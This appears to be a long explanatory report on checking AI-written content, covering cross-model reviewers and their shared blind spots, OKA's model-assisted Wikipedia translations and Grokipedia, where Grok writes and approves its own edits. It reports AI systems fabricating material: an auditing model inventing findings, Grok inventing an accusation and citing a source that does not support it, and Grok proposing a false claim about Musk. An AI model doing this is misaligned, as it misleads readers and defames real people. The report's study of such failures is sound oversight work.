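Disagreement between models can help people decide what to check first. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) examined 56,198 pages from 84 websites. Fixed rules and a cheap model sorted the pages, and a model reviewed 18,215 of them more thoroughly. The process produced 35,998 records of passages that might need attention and sent 21,452 to a queue for human or specialist review. Möller is developing a commercial audit service based on this kind of work.

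To compare models, Möller gave 191 flagged cases to DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model decided whether to keep each case for review, check it against an official source, or give it low priority. Of the 182 cases that could be paired, the models agreed on 138, or 75.8%. The other 44 went into a queue for people to settle.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Given how often each model used each label, chance alone would produce 48.4% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which uses the same correction for chance as Goel and colleagues' measure, is

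(0.758 − 0.484) / (1 − 0.484) = 0.53

Möller stresses that agreement between models measures consistency, not correctness, and "cannot close a case". Both models may have learned an old benefit rule and so approve an outdated page. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns of the same problem within a single model. In one set of results on graduate-level science questions, 48% of a model's consistent answers were wrong.

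A disagreement queue omits the errors that both models miss, whose expected number can be calculated with the joint-miss formula. Suppose two models each catch 70 of 100 wrong claims. If their misses are independent, they disagree about 42 of the wrong claims and both miss nine. With a correlation of 0.5, they disagree about only 21 and both miss 19.5. An operator could easily mistake the shorter queue for an improvement, even though the number of hidden errors has more than doubled. People should therefore also check a random sample of the claims that both models approved.

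Möller gives no human verdicts on the 44 cases, so we can't tell from the audit whether people found more errors in them than they would have in a random selection. In a separate test, results varied widely between models. Möller selected 300 pages that the first sorting had given low priority, deliberately including many risky ones, and a third model flagged 100 of them. On 100 cases from this sample, Kimi K2.6 identified 31 serious candidates for review and DeepSeek v4 Pro identified seven.

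### Choosing a second checker

Using a checker from a different model family may reduce shared blind spots only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

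The formula shows why the correlation has so little effect. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and raising the second checker's catch rate from 70% to 75% reduces it almost as much, to 14.6%. A checker from a different model family is worth choosing when the candidates are about equally good, but a weak one can easily be the worse choice.

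Song's results fit this. Claude's first review found 56 errors. A second Claude review found at most eight more, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as one review by each model, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third developer, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own text. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the same checker misses a larger share of errors as the writing model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler. Operators should therefore repeat the planted-error test whenever they upgrade the writing model.

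**Giving the checker the source.** A checker needs the original source, whether it is checking a compiled page, as at Tencent, or a translation, as in the next case. If it sees only the draft, it has to rely on memory, where errors it shares with the model that wrote the draft do the most damage. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical opened the cited papers and caught 47% of citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. On machine learning papers, it caught 53%, and the best of the others caught 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models were familiar enough with that literature to judge many citations from memory. A company's private documents are probably at least as hard to check from memory as the astrophysics papers.

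Having the source is not enough to make checkers independent, since Kohli's judges had both texts and were not. Skepthical still missed about half of the citation errors. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, which is a good reason to make reading the source compulsory.

A checker that fails to read the source may also invent findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Pro web addresses for documents that contained planted errors. Across one batch of three documents and one of seven, it found 18 of 30 errors. Across six batches of eight, it found 4 of 144 and reported absurd phrases, such as "telepathic squirrel", that appeared in none of the documents. Failed downloads seem a likelier cause than batch size, since eight documents are barely more than seven, but the study can't separate the two.

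Putting the source text in the prompt avoids this problem. Code can also reject any finding whose quotation doesn't appear in the text. In Möller's audit, code could not find the quoted passage for 4,631 of the 35,998 records, or 13%. This check can confirm that a passage exists, but not that the model's objection to it is sound.

A general request to review a page doesn't specify which claims to check. Skepthical instead extracts the main statements and checks each one. No experiment here isolates the effect of checking claims individually, but more specific instructions clearly helped two models. In the astrophysics papers, replacing a one-sentence prompt with detailed instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's catch rate from 37% to 53% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 12% to 37%, while GPT-5.5's barely changed.

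The system should also keep a verdict for every claim. In a planted-error test by Fang and colleagues, their reviewer caught 27% of logical errors and three rival systems caught 15 to 21%. Some of the errors counted as missed were in the reviewer's log but not in its final review. Keeping a separate verdict for each claim would prevent that loss, but it would still miss omissions, because a missing qualification is not a claim on the page. To find those, the checker has to list the conditions and exceptions in the source and look for each one on the page.

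A checker that flags more will usually catch more errors, but someone has to review the flags, including the false alarms. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 errors but made 704 comments on ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were sound. Zubeldia and colleagues judged fewer than 10% of most systems' flags on unaltered papers to be clearly false. For flags about mathematics, however, the rate was 30% in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine learning papers.

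Outdated knowledge also causes false alarms. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other developers sometimes reported that real tools or features didn't exist. A wiki about recent events would probably get many such flags, and a model that acted on them automatically would delete correct statements.

A second checker catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a batch contains 50 wrong claims and 950 correct ones. Each checker catches 70% of the wrong claims, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Each also wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims, independently of the other.

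| Claims sent to a person | Wrong claims caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Those one checker flags | 35 | 48 |
| Those either of two checkers flags | 40 | 93 |
| Those both checkers flag | 30 | 2 |

Sending a person everything that either checker flags catches about five more wrong claims than using one checker, but adds about 45 false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the extra flags takes more than eight hours. Requiring both checkers to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 20 wrong claims, compared with 15 for one checker. The gap in false alarms between the two rules narrows if the false alarms are correlated too. At a correlation of 0.5, the first rule would produce about 70 false alarms and the second about 25.

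## AI translations on Wikipedia: when human review lets errors through

A second model can only flag possible errors for a person to judge. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit, relies even more on human review. It pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models and requires them to review every sentence. In January 2026, volunteer editors on English Wikipedia found that some of these translations cited sources that did not support the text. By March, the editors had restricted OKA's translators.

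In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports that about 80 translators have published 10,000 articles in three years, roughly half of them in Spanish and Portuguese. Most of these articles began as AI drafts, so whether errors reach readers depends largely on human review.

### The stated checks

The translator first decides whether an article is suitable, and a model drafts the translation. The translator is then supposed to check the facts and citations and adapt the wording. In an April 2026 copy of its instructions, OKA tells translators to check each link and reference by hand and make sure the model has not invented anything. Zimmermann told 404 Media, for *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, that senior editors also review samples, especially from newer translators.

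English Wikipedia adds another gate. Because OKA pays its translators, they have to submit new articles as drafts, which volunteers accept or decline.

The stated rules clearly require only one of these three groups of reviewers, the translators, to open the cited sources. In a February 21 copy of the Wikipedia discussion about OKA, hosted by the search company Kagi (2026), one volunteer recalls accepting a few OKA drafts without looking for translation problems and doubts that doing so is part of the job. Another says that one reviewer found serious problems that several others had missed. This volunteer explains that OKA's drafts are very long and mostly sound, and that reviewers have much worse submissions to deal with. Volunteer reviewers may therefore catch almost none of the citations that don't support their sentences.

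The instructions also have a small design flaw, because the standard prompt asks the model to start its output with a template that submits the draft for volunteer review. The text therefore contains a request for approval before the translator has read it. It would be safer for translators to add the template themselves after checking the draft.

### What the editors found

An editor called qcne opened the discussion on January 19, on a noticeboard for Wikipedia's administrators, with a list of complaints going back to October 2022. The early complaints were mostly about clumsy machine translation, duplicate articles and poor English, while the recent ones were about content. One translation had a passage on river transport, though the corresponding section of the French article was empty. Another described Acadian folklore as "rich and varied", which the French text did not.

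The most serious example was an article on the French Senate election of 1879. OKA's translator had added it in a single edit and marked all of it as a translation, but only half came from the French article. The first two sections were new, and their source for the electoral system was two pages of a dictionary of ministers. Those pages discuss four unrelated men who had all died long before the election.

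Zimmermann discusses what seems to be the same case, and attributes the error to a bad editorial decision rather than a mistranslation. He argues that the main risk arises when translators add content or fill gaps. But OKA had encouraged them to do this in its instructions, where it suggested finding new sources for unsourced passages and invited translators to expand articles or write their own. Zimmermann says translators now may not expand the text and must leave out any sentence whose sources they have not checked. The April copy of the instructions still contained the older advice.

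Oversight also failed at the top when Zimmermann, during a related discussion, removed a warning tag from a section that contained fabricated sources. He later said he had misunderstood whether the section was a translation or an addition, and called this an isolated error. Other editors deleted the section, but a fabricated source elsewhere in the article remained until someone checked the article again.

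### The La Bourdonnaye citation

The clearest example of an unchecked claim comes from a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family. According to the draft, the family originated in a lordship in Trégomar, Brittany, with a citation to page 147 of a book.

In January, Zimmermann had asked on Wikipedia's policy forum whether a new rule on model-written text also banned translations like OKA's. During that discussion, Ilyas Lebleu, an editor who founded a project to clean up AI-written text, checked the book and found that page 147 covers families from Cadelac to Cado. The La Bourdonnayes appear on page 114, which doesn't mention an origin in Trégomar. Qcne then quoted the finding in the noticeboard complaint.

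The draft therefore had two errors, a wrong page number and an unsupported claim. A reviewer who corrected only the page number would have made the citation look better and left the claim in place. Drafts are public, but the problem may have misled few readers because Lebleu found it before the article left draft. The translator may not have finished checking, although Lebleu suspected that nobody had opened the source.

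The claim could have come from the French article, the model or the translator. To find out which, an investigator needs the version of the French article that the translator used, the model's unedited output and the submitted draft. OKA instructs translators to save the first two in a Google document, so the evidence may exist, but Wikipedia's editors presumably can't see it. The page history is a poor substitute because, according to critics in the discussion, OKA's translations usually arrive in one edit, which combines the model's mistakes with the translator's.

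The origin also determines which check would have worked.

| Error | Comparing the translation with the French article | Opening the cited source |
|---|---|---|
| New sections on the 1879 election | Finds it | Finds it |
| One source swapped for another | Finds it | Finds it only if the new source doesn't support the claim |
| La Bourdonnaye claim | Finds it only if the French article differs | Finds it |
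| Unsourced sentence copied from the French article | Misses it | There is no source to open |

Part of the first comparison needs no judgement, so a program could compare the two reference lists and report every new source and changed page number. It would have flagged the new sources in the election article, and a person could then have opened those first.

### What the spot-check can and cannot show

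On January 23, Lebleu, a native French speaker, checked five of OKA's translations from French.

| Article | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 May 1877 crisis | Some offline sources swapped without explanation, otherwise very good |
| 20,000 Colombian peso note | Very accurate |
| 1824 Saint-Louis coal mine disaster | A few changed words, otherwise very good |
| 1879 French Senate election | Two new sections, with a citation to unrelated pages |
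| 1914 French mobilization | Unsourced sentences, one of them contradicted later in the article, and minor translation errors |

Lebleu concluded that the average translation was good but that errors remained, especially where the French article had unsourced paragraphs or empty sections. This assessment is fairer than Lebleu's claim, made less than two hours earlier, that every closely reviewed translation contained such errors.

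Lebleu picked the first five articles in an alphabetical category. Because they weren't chosen for looking suspicious, the check is more informative than a list of complaints. But the sample wasn't random, since every title begins with a number and four of the five articles concern dated events in history. Even in a random sample, one badly flawed article in five would be compatible with a true rate from 4% to 62%.

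The spot-check also mainly tested whether the English matched the French. Lebleu could not easily get the offline sources, and the "very accurate" verdict on the banknote article came from comparing its two versions, which would not have revealed an error they shared.

Zimmermann offers a much lower figure. Well under 1% of the 10,000 articles, he writes, were ever flagged for problems of this kind, and systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or suspensions. But an article gets flagged only if someone examines it closely and notices the error:

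share flagged = share with an error × share examined × catch rate

Suppose 10% of the articles contain a serious unsupported claim, and editors closely examine 5% of all articles and notice the problem in 80% of the bad ones they examine. They would flag 0.4% of the articles, or 40 out of 10,000. They would also flag 0.4% if 1% of the articles were bad and they examined half of all articles. We can infer little about the error rate from the figure unless we know how many articles people examined. The figure also covers every language, but the dispute arose on English Wikipedia, which has fewer than half of the articles.

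Both sides in the discussion recognised the gap. One editor pointed out that most of the problems the clean-up project found had gone unnoticed for months or years. Piotr Konieczny, an editor who defended OKA, replied that nobody could be sure that unreported errors existed. Zimmermann himself expected people to find more examples if they looked.

Auditors could settle the question by picking random articles from each translator and opening a few citations in each. Sampling by translator matters because Zimmermann attributed many of the reported problems to two people. He told both to stop creating articles until they had reviewed all their earlier work. This is a sensible targeted audit, but it relies on the people who missed the errors the first time.

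Human checkers also raise false alarms. An editor reviewing a translation from Polish objected to the phrase "glazed staircase", and Konieczny, who is fluent in Polish, at first agreed that it was an error. He withdrew the objection after a third editor saw on Google Street View that the stairs seemed to be behind a large window and suggested "glazed stairwell". The same review did find real errors, including the use of "built" for a building the architects had designed. The translator corrected that and accepted the blame for describing some ordinary windows as rounded, so not every error in an AI-assisted translation comes from the model.

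### Time, skill and fluent drafts

In a job posting, OKA asked translators to publish 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on size, in up to 40 hours. That leaves two to eight hours per article. The starting pay was $397 a month, which Lebleu calculated as $2.29 an hour for full-time work.

OKA's own study suggests that even eight hours may be too short. In late 2025, it tracked 1,068 hours of work on 119 articles in 10 language pairs, or about nine hours per article. These articles may have been longer than usual, so the comparison is rough.

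Opening sources takes much of that time. One editor in the discussion spent an hour trying to verify four sources, or 15 minutes each. At that rate, a translator could check eight sources in two hours, or 32 in eight hours with no time left for anything else. Checking would be faster if the sources were already open and slower if the translator had to find a printed book. Volunteers can't check all the remaining sources later. One editor counted 738,000 added references credited to OKA's translators on its public dashboard, which would take about 184,500 hours to check at 15 minutes each.

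Zimmermann replies that OKA pays by the hour, with no quotas or bonuses for volume. Some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the hours worked, which he attributes to individual enthusiasm rather than pressure from OKA. Hourly pay removes the most direct reward for rushing. Still, the job posting set an expected range of output, and Zimmermann acknowledges that OKA talks to translators whose output is extremely low. Translators also earn the same for polishing sentences as for checking the cited books, but only the polishing is visible in the article.

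OKA could use its time records to find rushed work. Translators already log their hours for each article, so a program could divide that time by the number of references. A translator who logged two hours on an article with 60 references would have had at most two minutes for each one, even without doing any other work. A very low figure would be a good reason to check the article, though a high one wouldn't prove that anyone opened the sources.

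Several editors complained that some translators didn't know English well enough to notice obvious mistakes. Zimmermann responds that applicants must demonstrate idiomatic English before they receive funding. Good English helps translators catch awkward sentences and small changes of meaning, such as "built" for "designed". But the La Bourdonnaye claim reads well, so the translator would have had to check a French book to catch the error.

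Better models may make this kind of error harder to notice. Zimmermann reports that newer models write clearer drafts, so translators spend less time on awkward prose and can spend more on verification. That helps if they use the time that way, but clearer drafts also have fewer of the awkward sentences that would prompt a translator to go back to the original.

In OKA's study, translators changed 27% of the models' text. About 74% of their corrections fixed problems the model had introduced, and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article. Only 5 to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. A translator can therefore make dozens of corrections, feel that the review was thorough, and still miss an error that changes the meaning.

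The instructions may also make translators too confident, because they state that models correctly translate more than 90% of the text and rarely invent content. If the two kinds of correction were similar in length, the study implies that translators changed about 20% of the text because of the model (27% × 74%), though many of those changes may have been stylistic.

The study counts the errors that translators corrected, so it doesn't show how many they missed. It also can't separate the effects of time pressure, fluent prose and seeing the model's version first, because every translator worked from a model's draft. Researchers could separate these effects by planting unsupported claims in a set of drafts and randomly giving translators two or eight hours to check them. Half the translators would read the cited passage before the draft sentence and half afterwards. Some drafts would be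 fluent and others deliberately awkward. OKA could use the differences in catch rate to decide whether to spend its money on more time, a different order of work or better training.

### Sanctions and presumptive deletion

Some editors wanted to bar OKA's translators from editing articles directly. On January 23, an editor called asilvering proposed narrower rules. Translators would have to verify everything they added. A translator who received four correct warnings within six months about content that failed verification would be blocked at the next failure. Editors could then delete the blocked translator's contributions without examining each one, unless an editor in good standing took responsibility for them. The rules would apply only to future content. 404 Media reports that editors adopted the rules on blocking and deletion.

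Four warnings matches the number of levels in Wikipedia's standard warning messages, and the six-month limit keeps a beginner's early mistakes from counting forever. The block therefore comes at the fifth detected failure. How many failures have occurred by then depends on how many people notice:

failures before a block ≈ 5 / share detected

If volunteers detect 5% of the unsupported claims and issue a warning for each, a translator will have added about 100 such claims before being blocked. If the detected failures are spread over a longer period, the translator may never be blocked. OKA's own policy is stricter, since a second formal warning usually ends a translator's funding, but it also depends on somebody noticing the errors. One volunteer who supported the proposal doubted that editors would check any more than they already did.

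Presumptive deletion deals with a different problem, the effort of cleaning up. Normally an editor has to find the fault in each claim before removing it, which takes far longer than adding it did. Under the new rule, whoever wants to keep the text has to do the work. The rule requires a record of who added what, which OKA helps provide by labelling its articles and publishing a list of them. Editors will delete correct text along with the errors, probably a lot of it if Lebleu's five articles are typical. An editor could also take responsibility for an article, and so save it, after reading only the English and none of the sources.

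The rules cover only new content, so they don't address unsupported claims in the roughly 4,800 articles that OKA had already added to English Wikipedia. Those claims remain until someone audits the articles.

The proposed duty to verify everything caused the most disagreement. One experienced translator argued that a translator is no more responsible for the original article than a house painter is for a building's structure. Another editor worried that the duty would rule out anything cited to an offline source, such as a printed book. Asilvering answered that, given the concerns about invented content, editors could no longer assume that OKA's offline citations were accurate. Translators, Asilvering added, could ask a library or other editors for the pages. The next day, Konieczny and Zimmermann still objected to checking every offline source. Zimmermann warned that translation would become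 "effectively impossible" without an exception for these sources.

Several people favoured a compromise in which translators would check any source that was not in the original article. This would have caught the 1879 citations with a reasonable amount of work. But it relies on the original article being right, and another language's Wikipedia can contain the same kinds of errors. By April, Zimmermann had moved closer to asilvering's position, with the rule that translators must check the sources for every sentence they translate.

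### Wikipedia's rules on model-written text

On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia's editors accepted a general policy that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. The policy still allows editors to use them to copyedit their own writing and to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, so OKA can continue translating.

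Other measures focus on how a text was produced. Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate suspected model-written articles for speedy deletion. An automatic filter has looked for signs of model-written text since December 2025, and another has looked for citations that may come from a chatbot since September 2026. That same month, English Wikipedia's editing tool began warning people who paste text containing hidden data from the major chatbots. These measures may stop careless copying, but they are less useful for translations, because reviewers already know that a model wrote the draft and need to know whether the source supports each sentence.

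### A second model as an extra check

In March, Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA was introducing a review by a separate model. Translators would have to give it the finished draft and the original article, and ask it to look for discrepancies, omissions and inaccuracies. He called the first results "highly effective" but gave no figures. In April he wrote that OKA was still testing the prompts. In January he had also proposed a pilot in which translators would review each other's work, with results within weeks, but in April OKA was still studying the idea.

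The reporter objected that checking one model with another often fails, and cited a private school where AI checked questions written by AI and internal tests found a failure rate of at least 10%. Zimmermann agreed that the method "can absolutely fail", sometimes at very high rates, but said that OKA uses the second model in addition to human review.

This is a reasonable answer as long as the translators keep checking as carefully as before. Suppose a translator working alone catches 60% of errors and 40% escape. A second model that catches 70% of the differences between the two texts, independently of the translator, would reduce the share that escape to 12%. If the translator checks less carefully because of the second model and catches only 20%, 24% escape, which is still better than 40%.

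But the second model compares the translation only with the original article, so it can't catch an unsupported claim that the translator copied faithfully. The translator is the only check on these errors, and the share that goes uncaught would rise from 40% to 80%. OKA would see fewer mistranslations and might conclude that the review had improved. The planted-error experiments suggest that the two checks may also miss some of the same mistranslations.

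### What an approval should require

If a reviewer only has to press "publish" to approve an article, the approval is not evidence that they opened the source. To provide that evidence, the reviewer has to submit something that would be hard to produce without opening it.

The simplest requirement is a short quotation from the source. For each cited claim, the reviewer would enter the page they opened, the supporting words in the original language, and a verdict. The translator of the La Bourdonnaye draft would have had to look for support on a page about families from Cadelac to Cado. Even the right page has no sentence about Trégomar for them to quote.

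The reviewer also needs the exact version of the original article, the model's unedited output with the translator's changes marked, a list of new or altered references, and a scan or link for each cited page. It may help to show the source passage before the draft sentence, so that the reviewer forms a view of the source first. The review form should also accept "I could not open this source" as an answer, because a reviewer who lacks the source and can only approve or reject will be tempted to approve. A sentence that gets this answer should be left out or visibly marked.

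A dishonest or hurried reviewer could ask a model to invent the quotation. Code can compare quotations with digital sources, but a second person has to check some of the quotations from printed books. Senior editors could check five random citations from each article, which would take 75 minutes at 15 minutes each. If 10% of a translator's citations are unsupported, five checks have a 41% chance of finding one. Over ten articles, or 50 checks, the chance is more than 99%. This would identify careless translators quickly, and editors could then check the rest of their work.

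The sample should also include experienced translators. OKA reviews translators closely during their trial period and less as they gain experience, which makes sense for teaching beginners. But a translator who stops opening sources after the first year would face the least checking and might be publishing the most.

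## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia whose edits are approved by a model

Unlike OKA, which uses a second model in addition to its human reviewers, Grokipedia leaves approval entirely to a model. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia on October 27, 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, writes the articles, proposes most of the changes, and decides which to accept. Readers can ask for a correction but can't make one themselves.

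### How Grok writes and edits

xAI says Grok performs all the fact-checking, according to DW's *How unbiased is Elon Musk's Grokipedia really?* (2025). Four days after the launch, Musk said on a podcast that he had asked xAI to have Grok go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research them on the public internet, fix mistakes and "add a lot more context", according to the European Digital Media Observatory's *Elon Musk's latest move*. Each Grokipedia article is captioned "fact-checked by Grok", with the number of weeks since the check. Readers can't tell from the caption whether Grok opened the cited sources or only reread its own text.

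Grokipedia grew from about 885,000 articles at launch to 1,795,736 on December 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grokipedia 'Is Growing' After Surging to 1.8M Articles*. By mid-January it had about six million, so Grok must have added around four million articles in roughly two weeks.

Readers have been able to propose edits since November 2025. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a report by The Verge, describes the form. The reader highlights text, clicks "Suggest Edit" and summarizes the change, and can also add new wording and sources. The suggestion then appears in a public log as "in review", and later as "approved" or "rejected". Approved changes are later marked "implemented". In the first months, half of all suggestions received a decision within about three minutes.

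Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok was soon submitting more than three-quarters of the suggested edits itself, according to an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it was not simply approving whatever it proposed.

These rates don't show whether the decisions were right. If a share g of the suggestions are sound, and the model approves a share a of the sound ones and a share b of the unsound ones, then

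share approved = g × a + (1 − g) × b

A 70% approval rate could come from a perfect judge if 70% of the suggestions were sound. It could also come from a judge that approved 80% of sound suggestions and 40% of unsound ones, if three-quarters of the suggestions were sound. In that case, one in seven approved changes would be unsound. Someone would have to check a sample of decisions by hand to tell these cases apart.

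Some of Grok's rejections also had little to do with accuracy. It proposed mentioning that a politician had refused a television interview, then rejected the edit because the detail was too minor. On January 31, 2026, it proposed adding to Musk's article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although the batch released the day before mentioned him several times. Columbia Journalism Review doesn't report whether Grok approved that edit.

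### Five months without corrections

Decisions on suggested edits to Grokipedia stopped in late April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, looked up the 10,000 most common words in Grokipedia's page titles and collected the most-viewed pages for each. Of the more than 300,000 pages they collected, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit. Those pages had 225,496 suggestions in total. None had a decision dated in the previous three months, and 13,002 were still pending.

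To check whether Grok was still changing articles outside the queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the article text. If the sample were random, this would put the share of changed pages below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. But archives probably favour popular pages, so the limit may not hold for obscure ones.

During the freeze, some true statements became false and were not corrected. SpaceX went public on June 12, and several readers suggested adding this. In August, *Is Elon Musk's Grokipedia Dead?* (Gil, 2026) reported that the SpaceX page still described the share sale as an upcoming event. A person following the news could have fixed the sentence in a minute, but nobody outside the company could edit the page.

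DiResta and Robertson also found that the log of past decisions was unreliable. Each suggestion is tied to a highlighted passage. When Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia on March 14, many of those passages disappeared, and the system changed the status of suggestions it had already accepted to "rejected". The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their contents. Approval rates calculated from the current log may therefore be too low, and this could include DiResta and Robertson's own figure of 76.5% for factual edits before the freeze.

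Grok began working again in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. A new version of the site followed on September 30. It is unclear how much of the backlog Grok has since worked through.

### What outside audits found

*What did Elon change?* (2025), by Triedman and Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, was the first large comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. They compared the text and citations of Grokipedia's first release with Wikipedia's, but didn't test whether the statements were true.

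Grokipedia drew heavily on Wikipedia, though its articles were much longer. Mantzarlis reports in Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* that more than half of its entries largely emulate Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence permits copying, but the copied text makes an overall error rate hard to interpret. If 60% of the claims were copied and 1% of those were wrong, while 10% of the claims Grok added were wrong, the overall error rate would be 4.6%, less than half the rate in the part Grok wrote. Auditors should report the error rates for the two parts separately.

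Triedman and Mantzarlis found many more citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, to sites of every quality, and concluded that Grokipedia had largely dropped Wikipedia's restrictions on sources. They graded sites using the judgements of Wikipedia's editors and more general quality ratings. The general ratings matter because Musk rejects Wikipedia's standards, so a low grade from its editors alone would do little to settle whether a site is a poor source. They acknowledge that the lists they used are incomplete and not objective.

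The most notorious sources make up a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations. It cited InfoWars, a conspiracy website, 34 times, or about once per 26,000 articles. One of those citations supports a sentence about what InfoWars had published, for which InfoWars is arguably the right source. Counting citations by website doesn't show whether an article relies on a site for facts or only describes what the site published.

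In 2026, Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi published a comparison of heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. Many pairs were similar, but a considerable number diverged, and in those Grokipedia's news sources leaned further to the right than Wikipedia's. This is not evidence of false claims, since a right-leaning source can still be accurate. They also found that Grokipedia's articles had fewer references for their length. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had more citations, but the two findings can both be true because its articles are much longer.

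The evidence of false claims in Grokipedia comes from individual articles. PolitiFact found that Grok had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 list of Canadian indie rock songs. The Journal, an Irish news site, found that Grokipedia gave the wrong name for the man charged over a 2023 knife attack in Dublin.

The most detailed check is *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. Length doesn't easily explain the difference. At Grokipedia's error rate, 700 words would contain four errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 2% if errors occurred independently. Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up, so a check for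 invented facts would have missed most of the errors.

A second article merged Adair with a baseball coach of the same name. Checking each claim against sources can miss this kind of error, because each claim may well match a source about one Bill Adair or the other. To catch it, the checker also has to check whether the sources describe the same person.

People who check their own biographies know facts that other auditors would struggle to find, but their biographies aren't a random sample of an encyclopedia's articles. In his review *Grokipedia*, Wikipedia co-founder Sanger treats the article about himself as "fairly representative" of the site without testing whether it is. Nobody appears to have published an error rate from a random sample of Grokipedia's claims.

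### The accusation that never happened

Charlie Savage, a reporter at *The New York Times*, documented an error in his Grokipedia biography from publication to removal. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) found that the basic facts were accurate but a section on controversies contained invented events.

Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer, pleaded guilty to a false statement charge on August 19, 2020. According to Grokipedia, Andy McCarthy, a *National Review* writer, had published an article early that month accusing Savage of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement in a July 30 *Times* article. Neither article exists, and both supposed dates precede the plea. In the real dispute, later in August, Savage criticized McCarthy's articles, and McCarthy conceded the main point.

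The page cited a real source for the dispute, McCarthy's reply to Savage, in which McCarthy wrote that Savage "was quite right to call me on it". Anyone who opened the citation would have seen that it didn't support the accusation.

Savage suspects that Grok's instructions push it to find conservative criticism of its subjects, and that it invents some when it finds too little. That fits the pattern of accurate basic facts and false controversies. But confirming this would require seeing xAI's instructions, and a model told only to fill a "controversies" section might make similar errors.

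A reader using the name Virginia Belmont, who had already submitted more than 100 edits, then asked Grok to review Savage's blog post and correct whatever was wrong. Grok rejected the request on the grounds that it named no specific change, went beyond the highlighted heading, and relied only on a post by the article's subject, without independent confirmation.

Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, explains that an editor can correct a wrong date by citing a source that gives the right one, but a nonexistent article is harder to challenge because no newspaper publishes a notice that it never appeared. On the second attempt, Belmont challenged only the accusation about the plea agreement and added a Justice Department press release showing the date of the agreement. Grok approved the deletion on the grounds that a detailed article about the agreement was unlikely to have appeared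 before the agreement existed.

Grok also changed its assessment of the blog post. In the first decision, it treated the post as potentially biased because Savage, the subject, wrote it, but in the second it treated the post as reliable for the same reason. The second request was narrower and had better evidence, so approving it was reasonable, but that doesn't explain why Grok assessed the post differently.

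Neither decision mentions the simplest test, which was to check the source the page cited. A better rule would require Grok to delete an accusation when its source doesn't support it. Under that rule, Belmont would not have had to prove that something never happened.

The public record covers only parts of this error's history.

| Stage | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
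| Grok writes the accusation | An archived copy of the page | When the sentence first appeared and what Grok had read |
| Grok cites a source | McCarthy's reply to Savage | Whether Grok opened it |
| Grok rejects the first request | The request and Grok's reasons | What Grok searched for |
| Grok approves the second | The sources and Grok's reasons | Whether Grok looked for the two invented articles |

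The deletion came within days of Savage's first post, but he doesn't give the exact times of the decisions. The accusation can't have stood for much more than three months, because the site had launched only in late October, but exactly how long it stood is unknown. An investigator would need a full version history of the page to calculate this. To find the cause, they would also need a record of what Grok read when it wrote the paragraph. Grokipedia publishes neither record, though Karpathy's wiki does keep a full version history.

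Savage got most of the false claims about him removed or fixed. He had a public platform, knew the events in detail and was willing to keep trying. A little-known person might never notice the page about them, and anyone who complained between late April and late September would have received no decision.

### Errors that leave the site

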